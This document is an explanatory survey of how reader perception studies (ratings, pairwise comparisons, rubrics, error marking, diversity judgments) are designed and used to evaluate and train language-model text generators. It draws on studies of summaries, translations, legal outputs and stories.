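# Using reader perception studies to evaluate and steer language model text

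## What a perception study measures and how it can guide text generation

In a perception study, people read generated text and researchers record how they judge it or react to it. The readers may be crowd workers, experts or ordinary users. Researchers run such studies to rank text generators, choose their settings, and train them to produce text that readers prefer.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) describes a typical perception study. Readers from across the sciences and engineering compared original scientific summaries with versions simplified by a large language model. They favoured the model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70 of 92. The results for naturalness were closer, with 42 judgments of "no difference" and 14 for the original. However, the model tended to replace terms such as "latent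 variables" and "NP-hard" with generic paraphrases, which made the text easier but less precise.

These results show a developer which version did best, but not whether the model should keep simplifying or retain the technical terms, whether readers understood more or only felt that they did, or which part of the generator should change. In this case, the researchers had experts edit the model's output, which fixes those particular summaries but does not by itself change the model.

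### How a language model produces text

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the treatment lowered the risk of" it might give "stroke" 0.4, "death" 0.3 and "infection" 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). A separate rule, the sampling method, picks one token from this distribution. The program adds that token to the text, the model computes fresh probabilities, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

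$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the usual training objective, which is to choose the $\theta$ that minimizes $-\log p_\theta(x)$ over a very large collection of human-written text. A model that does well on this objective imitates that text well. The objective has no term for what a reader thinks of the model's text.

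Readers' judgments can guide text generation in two places. One is the sampling method, which is how the program picks tokens using the model's probabilities. The developer can change this method without changing the probabilities. The program can always take the most likely token, or it can draw at random, with temperature and truncation settings to control how often unlikely tokens come up. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took the most likely token when generating summaries for their final evaluations, because this worked better than the more random methods they had tried.

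Perception results can also guide training, which changes the probabilities themselves. Imitation has faults that changing the sampling method may not remove. Internet text contains insults and falsehoods, as Korbak points out, and a model that imitates it well will reproduce some of them. Stiennon and colleagues add that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms, although readers do, at least when they notice the invented fact.

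### Perception, preference, behaviour and correctness

Whichever part of the generator the developer changes, the aim is "better" text, which can mean at least four things. The first is how readers perceive the text, for example as clear, dull or trustworthy. The second is whether they prefer it to another text for some purpose. Perception and preference can differ, since someone may find a simplified summary clearer and still want the original for work. The third is what readers do, such as finishing the text, abandoning it or paying for it. The fourth is whether the text is correct or useful, which readers' opinions do not settle. A text may be useful, for instance, because people who have read it can answer questions about its subject.

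*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that how readers perceive a text can differ from how useful it is to them. The study used 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract from prompts with different aims, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the source. The 150 crowd workers had no medical training and did not know where a summary came from. They answered three multiple-choice questions about the research, rated the summary on five-point scales, and later wrote down what they could remember.

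Readers rated the GPT-4 and human-written summaries similarly. No GPT-4 version was rated significantly higher on any scale, and the only significantly lower rating was one version's score for background information. The GPT-4 versions also scored better on standard readability formulas. But readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The recall task showed no significant difference, so the evidence for a gap in understanding comes from only three questions per summary. Those questions are still a more direct test of understanding than asking people whether the text was easy.

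Readers' behaviour can also differ from their perception. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 readers a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story's content significantly worse under the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to give as much money and work to finish it. Almost 40% later said they would have paid less for the story if an AI had written it, even though the AI label had not reduced what readers offered. The drop in ratings may not hold for all fiction. In *Know Your Author*, a preregistered experiment with 254 participants and stories of about 200 words, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that an AI label did not systematically change the average ratings.

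Developers sometimes add a fifth goal, that the text should seem human, because they assume readers like this. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) tested that assumption on five existing collections of paired answers, with each pair labeled to show which answer was preferred. People chose the preferred answers in four collections, and an AI model chose them in the fifth. The paper scores human-like tone by using GPT-2, a small older language model, to compute how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" relative to "it said". The scores agreed reasonably well with four people's judgments of sample texts. In all five collections, the preferred answers were slightly less human-like than the rejected ones, by 4% in the collection with the largest gap. Greetings showed the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant.

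These differences are small, and the answers also differ in many other ways, so the results do not show that a human tone puts readers off. Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by training a model to sound less human. Readers chose its answers 40% of the time and the original model's 36% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. It is safer to conclude that developers can remove much of the human tone without losing readers' approval.

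Whether a text seems human is also distinct from whether a human wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and tended to assume that the more readable one was human-written, but they found the human-written text easier to read only about 30% of the time.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Three terms from measurement theory help distinguish these properties, and the plain-language summaries can illustrate all three. A construct is the property that a question is meant to measure. For a publisher of health information, the construct is probably understanding, meaning whether a lay reader learns why the researchers did the study and what they found. Guo and colleagues used two measures of understanding, a rating of how easy the summary was to understand and the multiple-choice questions.

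Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same answer. The ease rating would be reliable if readers gave a summary about the same rating when they read it again a week later.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. The ease rating failed here as a way to choose the generator that informs people better, because it did not distinguish between versions that the questions did separate. It did carry some information about individual readings, since higher ratings went with better answers on all five scales. These effects were small, with each extra standard deviation of rating going with an increase of 0.037 to 0.048 in normalised accuracy.

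High reliability does not show that ratings measure comprehension. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 lay readers each read three health summaries written by experts and three that a language model had tailored to questions the readers had just asked a chatbot. Answers to the nine rating questions were highly consistent with one another, with an alpha (a measure of how closely answers to different questions move together) above 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. But the correlation between ratings and comprehension scores was at most 0.08 in either direction. This does not prove that ratings and understanding are unrelated, because with 50 readers, many of whom scored at or near full marks on comprehension, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation.

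On average, the tailored summaries earned both higher ratings and higher comprehension scores (9.83 against 9.03). Ratings favored the better kind of summary when Chan and colleagues compared two kinds, but missed a difference when Guo and colleagues did the same. A developer could not have told from the ratings alone which situation applied.

### From speech and video testing to language models

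Telecommunications engineers measured perceived quality well before there were language models to evaluate. They asked people to rate samples of speech or video and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union has standardised the procedure for video as ITU-T P.910. Researchers in the field call their subject Quality of Experience, the degree of a user's delight or annoyance with a service.

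In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to machine translations and automatic summaries in German. They told readers to disregard the content as far as possible and judge the language. Measuring language quality alone is legitimate, but a fluent mistranslation could score well. Their analysis found four dimensions behind the ratings of translations and four behind the ratings of summaries. Only complexity appeared in both sets, which suggests that readers apply different standards to different tasks.

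Research on text generation mostly used automatic metrics instead of reader studies. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a human-written reference. They can be computed without readers once the reference exists, but they penalise good paraphrases. Pham and colleagues recount that researchers had found by 2006 that such metrics agree only weakly or inconsistently with human ratings. In a recent study of summaries, Guo and colleagues found that neither BLEU nor ROUGE predicted how many questions readers answered correctly. Of ten automatic metrics, only one was a statistically significant predictor.

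*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them, with BLEU and ROUGE still prominent. The methods used alongside these metrics have changed. In 2025, 46% of papers had a language model grade the output, while 43% used human evaluation, down from 51% at the start of the period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the model's grades against people's.

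Researchers had long collected human judgments at the end of a project to find out which system was best. Stiennon and colleagues, building on similar earlier experiments, used them to train the system. They had readers compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and fitted a reward model (a model that predicts readers' judgments) to the choices. They then trained the generator to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Readers preferred these summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%.

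Part of the improvement came from length, because the trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the share of comparisons they won against the reference summaries by about five percentage points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

### The working cycle

The procedure behind that result is a loop that starts with defining the construct. In an earlier project on training from human feedback, the hired readers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, so the model learned to write summaries that the readers rated highly and the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary. They trained their readers on this definition and answered questions in a shared chat room. The readers then agreed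 with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). For the scientific summaries at the start, the developer would have to decide whether "understanding" includes knowing what "NP-hard" means.

Next the developer collects judgments under fixed conditions and turns them into an estimate. For two versions, a win rate is enough, such as 79% when one version wins 73 of 92 comparisons. For many generators, a Bradley–Terry model can place them all on one scale. Either estimate needs a margin of error, which should be wider than one calculated from the number of judgments alone if a few readers supplied most of them.

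The developer then changes the generator. Rewording the prompt is the easiest change to try, but it may not have the intended effect. When Guo and colleagues prompted GPT-4 specifically for simplicity, the resulting summaries received the lowest simplicity ratings. The other options are to adjust the sampling method or train the model on the judgments.

Finally, the developer tests the chosen setting again with new readers and new prompts. The setting may have suited only the original prompts, and the readers who helped choose it may have tastes that other people don't share. Stiennon and colleagues held back about 5% of their posts for validation and also tried their Reddit-trained models on news articles. The news summaries were nearly as good as the human-written references. Those references were a lower standard than they might seem, because readers preferred the first three sentences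 of an article to its reference summary.

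## Writing the questions and choosing the answer format

The working cycle starts with a construct, but developers do not always know which properties of a text their readers notice. If they ask only about clarity and grammar, they will not learn what else readers notice. To find out, researchers can run a preliminary study in which they offer readers many descriptive words, identify which words readers use in the same way, and reduce the list to a few questions. Pham and colleagues did this for German machine translations and summaries in the TextQ-German project.

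### Finding the properties that readers notice

A study can show how readers respond to a property only if its texts differ in that property. Linguists labelled the errors in candidate texts by type and severity, and Pham and colleagues chose texts that covered a wide range of both. The translations came from the best, middling and worst systems in a 2019 competition, and the summaries came from several kinds of older system.

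Readers described these texts on semantic differential scales, which psychologists introduced in the 1950s. Each scale runs between two opposed adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated", and the reader marks a point between them. Readers do not need to know what a linguist means by "coherence", and researchers can ask about many properties in a few minutes.

Pham and colleagues drew up about 40 adjective pairs for each task, starting from the most common errors. In a small pre-study, readers tried out all the pairs and then rated how helpful each was, which left about 20 pairs per task. The pairs dropped from the translation list included "good–bad", "pleasant–unpleasant" and "informative–bland".

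In the main study, 350 readers judged translations and 425 judged summaries. All were native German speakers, and they knew that the texts might contain errors but not that machines had written them. They began with a practice text that was obviously good or bad, and anyone who rated it in the wrong direction was asked to reconsider. Each reader then rated three texts, setting a slider from 0 to 6 for every adjective pair. The study covered 45 translations and 40 summaries.

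Each reader had to set about 60 sliders in ten minutes, 20 pairs for each of three texts, so some people clicked through without reading. Pham and colleagues discarded anyone who finished in four minutes or less, and anyone who gave a text the same value on every pair. They also repeated two pairs for each text and removed readers whose two answers differed too much. This left about 10 to 20 ratings per text. Since 425 readers rating three summaries each would produce about 32 ratings per summary, these checks probably removed more than a third of the summary data. A developer planning a similar survey would need to recruit extra readers to make up for that loss.

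The next step was factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. It treats each group as the sign of one hidden property, called a factor. With four factors, the model for a reader's answer to question $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \lambda_{j3} f_3 + \lambda_{j4} f_4 + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the rating on question $j$, $f_1$ to $f_4$ are the text's positions on the four factors, and $e_j$ is the part of the rating that the factors don't explain. The weight $\lambda_{jk}$ is the loading of question $j$ on factor $k$. Ratings and factors are measured in standard deviations. Suppose two translations differ by one standard deviation on the factor that Pham and colleagues named precision and are equal on the other three. The model predicts that their "precise–vague" ratings will differ by 0.95 standard deviations and their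 "clear–chaotic" ratings by 0.58, because those are the two questions' loadings on precision.

Pham and colleagues removed pairs that the factors explained poorly or that loaded about equally on two factors, which left eight pairs for each task.

| Task | Dimension | Adjective pairs and their loadings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Precision | precise–vague 0.95; complete–incomplete 0.82; unambiguous–ambiguous 0.76; clear–chaotic 0.58 | 53.2% |
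| Translation | Complexity | simple–complicated 0.92; direct–ponderous 0.81 | 8.4% |
| Translation | Grammaticality | grammatical–ungrammatical 0.96 | 10.5% |
| Translation | Transparency | neat–confusing 0.92 | 8.0% |
| Summary | Linguistic logic | complete–incomplete 0.94; precise–vague 0.88; coherent–incoherent 0.84; logical–illogical 0.80 | 54.4% |
| Summary | Complexity | simple–complicated 1.00; straightforward–complex 0.78 | 14.3% |
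| Summary | Clarity | unambiguous–ambiguous 0.73 | 10.6% |
| Summary | Predictability | predictable–unpredictable 0.70 | 2.6% |

The names in the second column are the researchers' own labels. The analysis itself supplies only the groups and the numbers.

### How far to trust the dimensions

Four of the eight dimensions are measured by a single adjective pair. Evidence for a hidden property comes from answers to several differently worded questions rising and falling together, which one question cannot show. "Transparency" may be a real dimension of translation quality, or it may only reflect how German readers understand the words for "neat" and "confusing". Predictability is the weakest dimension, since it also has only one pair and explains 2.6% of the variance in the summary ratings.

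Pham and colleagues report that four factors fit the data well in both tasks, but this is weak evidence for the four factors. A model with four factors and eight questions has 34 free parameters to reproduce 36 variances and covariances, so it would fit almost any data well. They also used the same ratings to choose which pairs to drop and to test the fit.

In both tasks, the first factor explains more than half of the variance. This may be a halo effect, in which readers form a general impression of each text and let it influence most of their answers. Translations with one serious fault may also tend to have several, so that precise texts really are more complete and less chaotic. Ratings of these texts alone cannot separate the two explanations, but researchers could do so by adding one type of error to a text and checking which ratings fall.

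Readers may still notice a property that is missing from the final dimensions. "Fluent–non-fluent" dropped out of both lists during the factor analysis, although fluency is one of the most common criteria in research on generated text. The procedure removes words that overlap with several dimensions. Truth is missing because readers were judging only the language. One summary described an Austrian poet and hymn writer who became famous as the first ambassador of the People's Republic of China. Readers gave this implausible text an average of 3.9 out of 6 for clarity and 3.5 for linguistic logic.

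Pham and colleagues then checked whether a shorter survey would be enough. They kept the pair with the highest loading for each dimension and asked new readers only those four questions, 425 for translations and 120 for summaries. After they removed outlying texts, the correlations between the two rounds were around 0.8. The only significant difference in average ratings was half a point on the complexity of translations. This is good evidence that four sliders give much the same scores as twenty, with far less effort for the reader. The result does not confirm that there are four dimensions, because a survey with one question per dimension cannot test how questions group together.

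The team later collected ratings of text from large language models, partly to train models that predict such ratings. They used the four questions and brought back "good–bad" as a separate overall score. They suggest that these newer translations contain fewer obvious grammatical errors, which may make the four dimensions harder to tell apart. Developers who work with recent models should therefore repeat the first study on their own texts before adopting its questions.

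### Naming and defining the criterion

Most researchers skip this groundwork and choose their criteria directly, often without defining them. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers that reported human evaluations of generated text and counted more than 200 different terms for the qualities that readers had judged. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) warned that it was generally unclear which evaluations were comparable. If two papers report "coherence" but the researchers asked readers different questions, the results can differ even when the systems are equally good.

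The more recent survey by Yang and colleagues shows that these names are still hard to sort. Merging similar spellings would have combined "factual correctness" with "factual consistency". Correctness usually means that a statement is true, while consistency means that it agrees with the source text, so a summary that repeats an error in its source is consistent but incorrect. The team instead used language models to assign each criterion to a category in a published taxonomy of 111, and had to add six more. Two people who checked a sample of 155 assignments gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But the models saw only each criterion's name, not its definition, so the survey cannot show how often researchers used one name for two different questions.

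Papers also often omit which quality an automatic metric is supposed to measure. In 50 papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric included this information, depending on who did the reading.

Their taxonomy separates criteria by what the reader must compare the text with: nothing beyond the text itself, the input, a reference answer, or some standard in the outside world. This suggests wording each question so that the comparison is clear. "Is this summary accurate?" could mean accurate to the article or accurate to the facts. "Does the article support every statement in this summary, whether or not the article is right?" removes that ambiguity and shows that the reader needs to see the article. The question should also name the purpose, since "clear enough for a patient" and "clear enough for a specialist" are different criteria. Even then,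 some variation will remain because readers can understand a word such as "helpful" differently.

Researchers can make their studies easier to compare by publishing the exact question wording, the scale and the instructions. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for reporting these details, with multiple-choice questions about how researchers elicited answers.

### Five formats for the answer

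The same question can have several answer formats. A developer comparing the clarity of two summaries can ask readers to score each one or to pick the clearer one.

| Format | What it records | What it loses | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | How good each text seems on a fixed scale | Differences smaller than one step of the scale | One short judgment per text | Readers use the scale differently, and their standards drift |
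| Pairwise comparison | Which of two texts is better | The size of the difference, and whether either text is any good | Up to $n(n-1)/2$ judgments for $n$ texts | Without an "equal" option, indifference looks like preference |
| Ranking | The order of several texts | The same as pairwise comparison | One long judgment per group of texts | Readers lose track of long lists and guess at the middle |
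| Rubric | Which items on a list of criteria a text meets | Any quality missing from the list | Experts to write the list, and time to apply it | Halo effects, and ties on most criteria |
| Error marking | Where the faults are and of what type | The merits of the text and its overall effect | Trained readers and close reading | Readers miss errors, and the weights for different errors are arbitrary |

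Single ratings are the only format in the table that gives an overall level directly. From a mean opinion score of 2 on a seven-point scale, a developer can tell that a system is poor even if it beats every rival. However, readers must decide for themselves what a 5 means. Some are stricter than others, and a reader's standard can drift during a session, so that a mediocre summary looks good after several bad ones. Random ordering spreads the effects of drift across systems. Subtracting each reader's average rating corrects for constant strictness or leniency, but not for drift.

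Ratings also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate a language model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a 7. A reader who has given one answer a 7 can't give a better answer a higher rating.

Even so, averages can show a clear difference. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) compared stories that models wrote from complete instructions with stories they wrote from instructions given one piece at a time. Three readers rated 50 pairs of stories from 1 to 5, and their individual scores varied substantially. On average, the stories written from complete instructions still scored 0.53 points higher for structure (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.74). For originality the difference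 was 0.19, and the interval just included zero. The readers saw both stories in a pair while scoring them, so their ratings were probably more like comparisons than the scale suggests.

Comparisons avoid the problem of strictness, because a strict reader is strict with both texts. But if two summaries each win half the time in a forced choice, readers may see no difference between them, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. An "equal" option helps to tell these cases apart. In the study of simplified scientific summaries, a forced choice would have turned every "no difference" answer about naturalness into a vote for one text. Researchers can also learn something about how strong a preference is by offering more than two answers, as Singh and colleagues did with a five-level preference scale in a separate test.

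Rankings collect comparisons efficiently, because a reader who puts four texts in order has implicitly compared six pairs after reading each text once. Those six comparisons are not independent, since one misplaced text can affect three of them. A ranking also forces the reader to be consistent, so it cannot record that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Three separate comparisons can record this cycle, which is a useful sign that the texts differ in more than one respect.

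Error marking gives the developer the most direct guide to repairs. The linguists on the TextQ-German project sorted errors into categories such as morphological, syntactic and lexical, which point to different faults in a system. Turning the marks into a score is harder, because someone must decide how many clumsy phrases equal one mistranslation. Error marking also doesn't show whether a text without errors is dull or badly suited to its purpose. The method depends on readers who can spot the errors, and a lay reader who does not know that a date is wrong will leave it unmarked.

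### Rubrics and comparisons in legal work

Researchers seldom test two formats on the same tasks with the same pool of readers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so with 51 practising lawyers who had 3 to 35 years of experience. The 30 tasks came from commercial legal practice, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or checking a contract for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, awarding points for required content, structure and style, and subtracting points for invented or irrelevant material.

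To compare the two formats, the researchers needed a right answer that came from neither. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write outputs at three intended levels: excellent, good and intermediate. For each output, the instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, to the same level. Lawyers alternated from task to task between scoring one output of each level against the rubric and comparing the three outputs in pairs. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

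The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did. Yang, Chen and colleagues pooled the lawyers' answers for each task, using a Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. They then calculated the rank correlation between the pooled results and the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, −1 is a complete reversal and around 0 is no relation. The average across tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Individual judgments favored the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% with rubrics, where 50% is chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score.

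The two measures look so different because pooling cancels out individual mistakes. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 67% chance of choosing the better output, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. So a correlation of 0.908 does not mean that individual lawyers could reliably tell the levels apart. Pooling rubric scores helps only if the rubric rewards the qualities that differ between levels, because otherwise adding readers just gives a more precise measure of the wrong qualities.

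That seems to have happened to some extent. On about three quarters of the criteria, outputs of different levels scored the same. The rubrics may have checked for content that all three outputs contained, such as a required clause, while the levels differed in how deeply they analysed it. One task's rubric had only two criteria, which leaves little room to separate three levels. The result is therefore evidence against these rubrics, and a rubric that listed the six manipulated qualities might have done much better. The comparisons also did not allow ties, so lawyers had to choose even when they had only a slight preference.

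Length is a more serious complication. The output with the higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer text would have scored almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, Yang, Chen and colleagues regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, then had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

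To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, they assumed that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. The estimate for the remaining third is uncertain, ranging from about 6% to 57%. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a thorough legal analysis needs space, and the regenerated texts may also have improved as they got longer. But the experiment shows that quick comparisons can favor longer texts, so developers should check for this whenever one system writes more than another.

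The quality differences were also artificial because all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. Holistic comparisons may work less well when readers have to weigh one quality against another.

The time saved also depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs need three rubric scores or three comparisons, but ten need ten scores or 45 comparisons if readers see every pair. At the median times in the study, ten outputs would take about 47 minutes with rubrics and 86 with comparisons. The two methods take the same time at about six outputs. Developers can save much of the comparison time by using only some of the pairs.

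### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues examined whether ratings and comparisons of the same texts lead to the same preferences. People rated single answers from 1 to 7. They also compared those answers in pairs, choosing one or marking the two "equal". The instructions for both formats asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 were equal. In 500 comparisons, the converted ratings disagreed with the direct choices 58% of the time. When GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of judgment, they disagreed 59.4% of the time.

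This count includes ties, so it doesn't show that people usually reversed their preferences. If a reader gives both answers a 6 and then prefers one of them in a direct comparison, that counts as a disagreement, although the reader has only made a finer distinction. The figure is still high, given that two unrelated sets of judgments would disagree about 67% of the time if the three outcomes were equally common.

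Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Readers saw the answers in the inconsistent pairs as closer in quality than those in the consistent pairs, and judgments between similar answers are the easiest to change. Readers also disagreed with each other within a single format, where one reader's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side said "equal".

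The answer format may also change what readers pay attention to. Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which people rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison. The effect is plausible, since an error is easier to notice next to an answer that gets the same point right, but a single example does not show how common the effect is.

The answer format can also affect which system appears better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of a model, one using ratings and one using comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. When people judged the results by comparison, the version built on comparisons led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the version built on ratings led by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison version led by 4 points and the ratings version by 5. That 1-point gap is too small to show that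 the order reversed, but the comparison version no longer had a clear advantage. A developer who collects feedback and tests the result in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Unlike *JudgmentBench*, this study had no intended order of quality, so it cannot show which format was right.

### Asking about diversity

Readers cannot judge some properties, such as diversity, from a single text. A chatbot may give the same witty answer every time it is asked "How are you today?", and ratings of that answer will not reveal the repetition. The originality scores in the creative-writing study have the same limit, since a model could score highly for one story and then produce the same story again. To measure the diversity of a model's outputs, researchers must show readers a set of texts it produced from the same prompt.

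In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) studied how to ask about the diversity of a set of responses. They distinguish diversity of form from diversity of content. For example, "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" all give the same answer to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" in different words. The replies "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content.

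As in the legal study, the researchers created the differences themselves. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either diverse or similar content, and to vary the wording in both. Other readers then rated the sets on a five-point scale. These ratings distinguished the two types of set much better than automatic metrics did. Metrics that count repeated words and phrases did particularly badly, because the wording varied in every set.

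Tevet and Berant also compared several ways of asking. One was to have readers judge how similar each pair of texts in the set was, and to define diversity as the negative of the average similarity:

$$\text{diversity}(S) = -\frac{1}{\binom{|S|}{2}} \sum_{i>j} \text{similarity}(s_i, s_j)$$

Comparing every pair in a set of ten texts takes 45 judgments, and asking readers directly about the diversity of the whole set worked better. Asking them to rate form and content separately was not effective. The results did not show whether it is better to have readers rate one set or choose the more diverse of two.

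In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets of texts that were diverse but badly written. The settings that make a generator's output more varied often also make it worse, so readers who mark down bad writing would underestimate the gain in diversity, and a developer might conclude that the setting had no effect. Tevet and Berant therefore asked readers about the quality of one of the texts first, which let them record their dislike separately, and then told them to ignore quality when they judged diversity.

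They also recommend that readers write their own reply before rating the set, which ensures that they have read the prompt. They advise limiting each set to ten texts, because people found larger sets hard to judge. These recommendations come from small pilots, so a developer should test them before relying on them.

### Choosing a format by purpose

The format should depend on the decision that the answers will inform:

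- **To choose between a few versions of a generator**, use pairwise comparisons with an "equal" option. Randomise which text comes first, and check whether the winner is simply longer.
- **To decide whether text is good enough to publish, or to track quality over time**, use single ratings. Include some of the same texts in every round, so that a change in readers' standards does not look like a change in the generator.
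- **To put a small group of outputs in order**, use a ranking if the texts are short enough for readers to keep in mind together.
- **To find out what to repair**, use error marking when the faults are visible in particular words or sentences, and a rubric when the text must meet known requirements. Before using a rubric to compare systems, test whether it separates texts that experts already agree are better and worse.
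- **To measure diversity**, ask for one rating of a whole set, after a separate question about quality.

If developers do not yet know which properties matter to readers, they should start with adjective pairs and use the results to write the questions. If a decision would be hard to reverse, they should also repeat part of the study in a second format. If a different system does better in each format, they should read the texts on which the results disagree before choosing a system.

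## Choosing readers, texts and viewing conditions

A win rate depends on the readers, the texts and how the texts are shown. If any of these differ in actual use, a generator that won 60% of comparisons in a study may have a different win rate there.

### Crowd workers, experts and intended users

Developers can recruit four kinds of reader. Crowd workers do short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Trained readers have learned to apply the researchers' definition of quality, like the people who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. Domain experts know the subject or the craft, and intended users are the people who will read the text in practice. These groups overlap. The crowd workers who read medical summaries for Guo and colleagues had no medical training, so they were also close to the intended users.

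The best-known evidence that this choice matters comes from 2021 studies of models that are now long out of date. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a model had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when they saw human and GPT-2 texts, and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when they saw human and GPT-3 texts. The researchers then gave new workers brief training. Accuracy reached only 55% with the most effective kind, three practice texts with the answers explained, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

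The workers were guessing who wrote each text, which is a different task from judging its quality, but their explanations show what they paid attention to. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned meaning. Readers who judge mainly by form will miss errors that fluent models still make, such as invented facts.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as raters of short stories. Both groups rated fragments of up to 150 words, written by Reddit users or by a GPT-2 model trained on such stories, for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The teachers rated the human stories higher. Crowd workers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar average ratings, so a developer relying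 on them would have concluded that GPT-2 wrote as well as people did. When workers saw a human and a generated story for the same prompt together, they also rated the human one significantly higher. The similar averages were therefore partly due to the viewing conditions, not only to the workers' lack of skill. The teachers also had difficulty with the generated stories, taking longer to rate them than the human ones and agreeing less about them.

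In machine translation, the choice of readers affected a public ranking. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated English to German and Chinese to English translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, including some by people. Professional translators marked every error in context, and each major error counted as much as five minor ones. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the official one. Human translations ranked clearly above the machine translations, and some systems with low official ranks moved up a long way.

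This comparison changed several things at once. The official readers had given scores from 0 to 100 instead of marking errors. For Chinese to English, they were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one, not with the Chinese original. For English to German, they were a mix of researchers and translators. To help separate these effects, Freitag and colleagues also asked a second group of professionals to give simple ratings from 0 to 6. Those ratings put the systems in the same order as the error marks did, which suggests that the readers mattered more than the format. However, the researchers chose the error weights partly because they produced this match. Of the six weightings they list for each language pair, twelve cases in all, only five produced matching orders.

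Freitag and colleagues paid professionals about the same as crowd workers for simple ratings, so cost was not a good reason to use the crowd. Error marking cost three times as much. The drawback of the professional ratings is that they came from only six people per language pair, each of whom judged thousands of segments.

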